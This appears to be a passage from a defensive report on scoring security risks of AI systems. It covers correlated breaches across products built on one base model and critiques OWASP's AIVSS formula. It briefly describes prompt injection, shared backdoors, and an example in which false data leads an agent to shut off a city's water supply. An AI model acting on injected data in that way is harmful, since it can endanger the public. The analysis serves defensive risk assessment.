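Scoring each system separately also misses the chance that many will fail together. Suppose 100 companies each sell a product with a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach this year. If the breaches are independent, the expected number is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If all 100 products are built on the same base model and fail only when it does, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will be breached together.

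For n products, each with probability p of a breach and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the number of breaches is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 100 products at 1 per cent, the standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is 0, about 3.3 when ρ is 0.1, and about 10 when ρ is 1. Even a modest correlation makes a very bad year much more likely.

A flaw in one popular software library can also affect thousands of products, but their makers can usually install the same patch within days. If AI systems share a backdoor or a susceptibility to some kind of injection, there may be no patch to install. Using different base models helps less than it might, because attacks often transfer between models.

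None of the 100 companies would see the danger in its own score, because that score is the same in both cases. The danger matters to those who bear the combined loss, such as an insurer, a government, or a hospital that bought ten of the products, but suppliers seldom tell them which model each product uses.

### What a rough ranking is good for

The clinics have to decide how to spend their security budget, and if they reject a flawed score, they may instead follow the hunch of the most vocal person in the meeting. A ranking can be useful even if the numbers behind it are not probabilities. For instance, if every published success rate is too high by about the same factor, the order hardly changes.

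The ranking of attacks is more reliable when the gaps between their scores are large. If the true success rate of hostile emails is between 0.3 and 0.7, the clinics' score is between 2.0 and 4.0. The clinics can be fairly confident that this attack matters more than one scored at 0.5, but they have no good reason to rank it above one scored at 2.5. Filling in the questionnaire may be useful apart from the score, because staff have to find out who can add to the training data and what feedback outsiders get.

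The risk with the highest score is not always the one to spend money on first. If a $10,000 control would reduce one score from 3.0 to 2.5, and a $500 control would reduce another from 2.0 to 0.5, the clinics should buy the $500 control first. FRAME leaves the choice of controls to later work.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has taken a different approach with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which begins with a CVSS score and adjusts it for the AI agent involved. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. The formula is

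AIVSS = [C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T] × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten grades, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as acting without human approval, using powerful tools, keeping long-term memory and changing its own code. T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.50 if neither is true. M is 1.00 with weak controls or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

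In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. The CVSS score is 6.9 and F is 7.5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1.00, the final score is 9.2, which moves the vulnerability from medium to critical. The higher score makes sense because the same flaw does more harm in a program that can act on the result.

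| | CVSS base score | FRAME | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the score | One vulnerability | One type of attack on one system | One vulnerability in one agent |
| Information about the threat | None | What a chosen attacker knows and can reach | Whether an exploit exists |
| Harm | Worst case on any system | The owner's own ratings | CVSS ratings, raised for the agent's abilities |
| How often people attack | No | No | No |

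AIVSS does little to separate minor flaws from serious ones in the most powerful agents. When F is 9 and T is 0.97, the formula without controls becomes 8.73 + 0.127 × C, where C is the CVSS score. A trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 3.0 gets 9.1, and a very serious one with 9.0 gets 9.9. Both results fall in the critical band, and OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent.

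A single judgement about the controls, by contrast, can outweigh everything else in the score. Strong controls multiply the score by 0.67, so even a 10 drops to 6.7, which is only medium. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and that should be corrected with experience.

OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in danger as the step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten rough grades as if they were measurements.

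The most useful part of AIVSS may be its advice for cases where a low CVSS score leads to a high final score. OWASP then recommends restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools or requiring human approval, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. If a patch can remove the flaw completely, the owner should install it, but OWASP's advice is right for prompt injection, which no patch removes.

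OWASP is also developing a method that uses decision trees instead of a formula. With such a tree, staff at the clinics might check whether criminals are already exploiting the flaw and whether the assistant can open patient records. If both answers were yes, the tree could lead to an instruction to remove that access today, and nobody would have to decide whether the risk was a 9.1 or a 9.4.
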